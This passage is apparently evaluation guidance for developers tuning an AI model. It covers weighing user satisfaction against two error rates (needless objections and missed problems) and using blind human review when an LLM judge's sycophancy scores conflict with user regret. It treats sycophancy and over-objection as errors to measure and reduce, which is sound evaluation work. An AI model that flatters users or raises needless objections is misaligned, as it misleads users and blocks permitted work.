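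When satisfaction falls instead, the two error rates can help the developer decide what to fix. If needless objections have risen, the users are probably right and the developer should fix the assistant. If they haven't and the assistant misses fewer problems, the developer can try warmer wording and then run the matched cases again, since training for warmth can bring errors back. If ratings are still lower after that, the developer should release the version that makes fewer errors anyway.

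Safety measures sometimes conflict, for example when an LLM judge's sycophancy scores fall but more users express regret. More automated grading won't resolve the conflict. Before the release, reviewers should read a random sample of conversations from each version, as well as the cases where users expressed regret, without knowing which version produced which conversation.
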